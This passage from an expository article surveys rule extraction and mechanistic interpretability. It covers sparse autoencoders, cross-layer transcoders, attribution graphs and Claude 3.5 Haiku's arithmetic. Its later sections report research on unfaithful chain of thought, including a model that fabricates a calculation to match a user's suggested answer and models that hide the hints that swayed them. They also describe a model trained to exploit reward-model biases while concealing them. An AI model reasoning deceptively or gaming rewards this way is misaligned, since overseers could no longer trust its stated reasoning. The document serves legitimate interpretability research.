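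Reviews since then show a large body of work on extraction. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) classified 132 methods for extraction and 117 for insertion, which it calls injection. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano) reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 were on extraction (29%), 71 on insertion (26%) and 123 on hybrid systems with symbolic parts built in (45%). Work on extraction levelled off after 2020, while work on the other two grew. Rules and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation, and there were still few studies with human readers.

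Stan and colleagues selected papers on explanation, so these counts don't measure how much neurosymbolic researchers care about it. Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed neurosymbolic research in general and found that 44 of 158 papers (28%) concerned explainability and trustworthiness. Most of the effort went into learning and inference.

Some researchers still present the lack of explanation as the problem to solve. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) cites it as a reason for neurosymbolic AI, and presents extraction as the way to question and correct a network. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, examine how symbolic systems can improve both explainability and reasoning. But Thanapalasingam, van Harmelen and van Krieken (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, name reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning as the design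 principles. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list explanation alongside efficiency, constraints and certification, and add that it may be optional where people already trust a model enough.

Explanation has thus become one aim among several, and reliable reasoning now gets more attention, probably in part because a symbolic program can check a network's output without explaining it. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how a network found it, and a "shield" blocks any action that breaks a written specification. Such checks work where someone can state exactly what counts as correct, but they do little to explain to loan applicants why they were refused.

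The names in a hybrid system can also fail to match what its network has learned. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network might learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. Every decision would be right, but a trace of the symbolic part would give "red light" as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian. The error would become dangerous if someone reused the network in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights. KBANN had the same weakness, because a unit's name could become wrong without making the network less accurate. For the neural part of hybrid systems, Marra and colleagues recommend methods that trace the network's own computation.

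### Features that people can name

Before anyone can trace a computation in readable terms, its parts need names. An early approach compared single units with concepts that people had already labelled. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe network dissection, which measures how well the area of an image that activates a unit matches the area that shows a concept:

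score = area in both / area in either

If a unit responds to 100 pixels, a bird's head covers 80 and 60 pixels are in both areas, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. Later researchers raised the scores by allowing logical combinations such as "(water or river) and not blue". These labels are close to extracted rules, but they describe only what a unit responds to, not how the network uses the response.

Many units resist any such label because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. Hinton's distributed representations had the same property. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity, x, as a much longer list of numbers, f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

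f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf

Here ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and training adjusts W, b and V to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a network uses a layer with only two activity values to represent three concepts. It could give each concept a direction: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts affect the first value, so it can't be interpreted on its own. If only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the activity is (−1, 1.73). The dot products of this activity with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, giving 0, 2 and 0, which correctly identifies the second concept.

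If the first concept is also present at strength 2, the activity is (1, 1.73) and the features come out as 1, 1 and 0, which are the right features at half the right strength. The method therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

After training, people name a feature by reading passages that activate it. The name is a judgement based on those examples, and it can oversimplify what the feature responds to. In one graph by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, a group of features labelled with Michael Jordan's name included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

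Naming a feature correctly also does not show that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues make this point about probes, classifiers trained to detect a concept in a layer's activity. A probe may succeed because the activity correlates with the concept, even if the network ignores that information.

### Tracing how features lead to one answer

A transcoder learns to compute a layer's output from its input through a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in the network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

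Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built Anthropic's method on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. The method replaces only the MLP layers. It has six steps:

1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
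2. Choose a prompt and an output token to explain, and record which features are active. Keep the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output. The result is an attribution graph.
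6. Group similar features by hand, name the groups, and test the graph by changing features in the original model.

The contribution in step 4 is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later feature. If the activity is 3 and the weight is 2, the contribution is 6. The later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. In the 1980s, MACIE ranked the facts behind a diagnosis by the same product of activity and weight, but its facts had medical names from the start.

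*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

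This resembles a reply to MYCIN's HOW command, which traced a conclusion back through an intermediate step. But the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step chain is only part of what produced the answer. The researchers selected this chain from a larger graph, whereas MYCIN's record listed every rule the program had tried.

### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a model built from the features alone, without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original. With their largest transcoder, it matched an 18-layer model on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out the easy cases, since it excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident. TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks much more often, but the trees chose between only two answers, while a language model chooses among thousands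 of tokens.

The error terms close this gap for one prompt at a time. With them, the graph reproduces the original output exactly, so its fidelity for that prompt is perfect by construction and is no evidence that the explanation is right. A better indicator is completeness, which is roughly the share of influence in the graph that comes from features and not from error terms. Features that the researchers remove to simplify a graph count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, simplifying the graph had this effect:

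| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Extracted rules also trade coverage for readability. The published diagrams give up even more coverage, because they show only a handful of named groups from the simplified graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull. The diagrams therefore have no equivalent of a fidelity score.

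Changing features in the original model gives more direct evidence. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so the evidence for links between neighbouring layers is stronger than the evidence for long chains.

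Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from these successes. Even there, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

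A later paper, *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, shows a different weakness by testing the method on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a set of single steps that gave the same outputs. The penalty on active features can encourage this. If A triggers B and B triggers C, a cross-layer feature for A can supply the effects of both later steps, so the transcoder needs no feature for B. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, but it omits a step the network took. DeepRED similarly removed intermediate steps when it substituted lower rules into upper ones.

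The same work found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers on a prompt that paired cities with countries, but the cross-layer graph did not show it.

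Other researchers can now check such results. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, and a public program called Circuit Tracer supports open models including Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens.

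The attribution graph shows parallel paths and no carrying. Two of the paths matter most. The first is approximate, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The second handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

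Experiments on the model largely supported this account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. But Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

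The features for pairs of digits exist partly for a mathematical reason. Before the cut-off at zero, the input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing g for that input,

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in a single step directly from the two numbers, and the pair features supply a step in between. Since transcoder features obey the same constraint as the model's own units, some of this structure may come from the tool.

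The model's explanation of how it adds differs from its computation because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever weight changes made its answers right. The carrying method it describes is like a surrogate that matches the network's outputs but not its process. When the model made a mistake, carrying would still give the correct sum, just as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were usually right when their network was wrong.

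The account still has some value because it shows that 95 is the right answer. Clancey complained that MYCIN could print the rules it had followed but could not explain why they were sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave a sound argument for its answer but did not describe the steps that had produced it.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that were not arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* had appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. These examples are good evidence that the feature does what its name suggests. A full account of how the model adds would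 also have to explain how it detects that such texts call for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, this text can affect the answer, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it. The text can still misrepresent how the model arrived at a step.

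Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation consistently ended at the new one. On a comparable problem using the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it always gave 8 for the root and reached the correct answer whatever the suggestion.

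That case was deliberately chosen. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often such omissions happen. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

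The test is fair because a changed answer is itself evidence that the hint mattered. But it covers only one kind of influence, so the rates do not measure how often the models' reasoning is misleading without a planted hint. Both models also date from early 2025. Still, the rates are low enough that a model's failure to mention a factor is poor evidence that the factor played no part.

Tracing can sometimes find what a model does not state. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those biases. In this model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format.

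One of the biases favoured ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. An inspector could not have learned this by asking the model. However, the researchers already knew what the model had been trained to do, and an unsuspected goal would be harder to find.

### Rules and programs from transformers

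An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. It resembles a justification by MACIE in this way, but it does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same when other parts of the input change. To obtain something like a rule set, researchers would need connections between features that hold for every prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read such connections directly from the weights of their transcoders. The main obstacle was interference. Millions of features share the same channels, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. For a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking connections higher when their features were often active together gave more sensible results, but it also promoted some connections with extremely small weights.

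They had more success with one narrow task, adding two numbers from 0 to 99. They ran all 10,000 sums and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. On this task, a chart of the inputs that activate a feature describes it completely, and most of the connections between features made sense. Features for particular numbers led to features for pairs, and those led to features for sums. This is the closest the method comes to a set of rules, but the set contains 2,931 features in the smaller, 18-layer model, while a schoolbook can explain addition in a few lines.

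Another approach is to design a transformer for extraction, as Das and Mozer did with recurrent networks. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted a transformer so that a program could convert it into readable Python code after training. On small tasks such as sorting, these models performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. The method does not explain transformers trained in the usual way, and the Python programs grow long as the tasks get harder.

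Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues returned to ordinary transformers in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. They looked for rules describing which words activate each feature. In one kind of rule, for example, if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes more likely. A second kind covers exceptions, such as "Montreal" making "English" less likely. A third kind depends on how often a word has occurred.

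About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most of the features well. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had exceptions. People who name a feature from the passages that activate it can easily miss these, because an exception shows only where the feature stays off. Explicit rules correct this weakness, but they have the same problem of scale that extraction has had since subset search. At 100 rules each, 10,000 features would need a million rules, and these would cover only the attention layers of a model that is tiny by current standards.
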